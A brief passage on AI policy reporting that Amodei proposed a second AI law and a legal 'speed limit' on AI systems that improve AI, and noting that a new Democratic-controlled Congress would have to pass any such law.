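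By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time for the second law on AI. By December he was also proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI, according to Parekh. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so any such law will have to pass a Congress that hasn't yet met.
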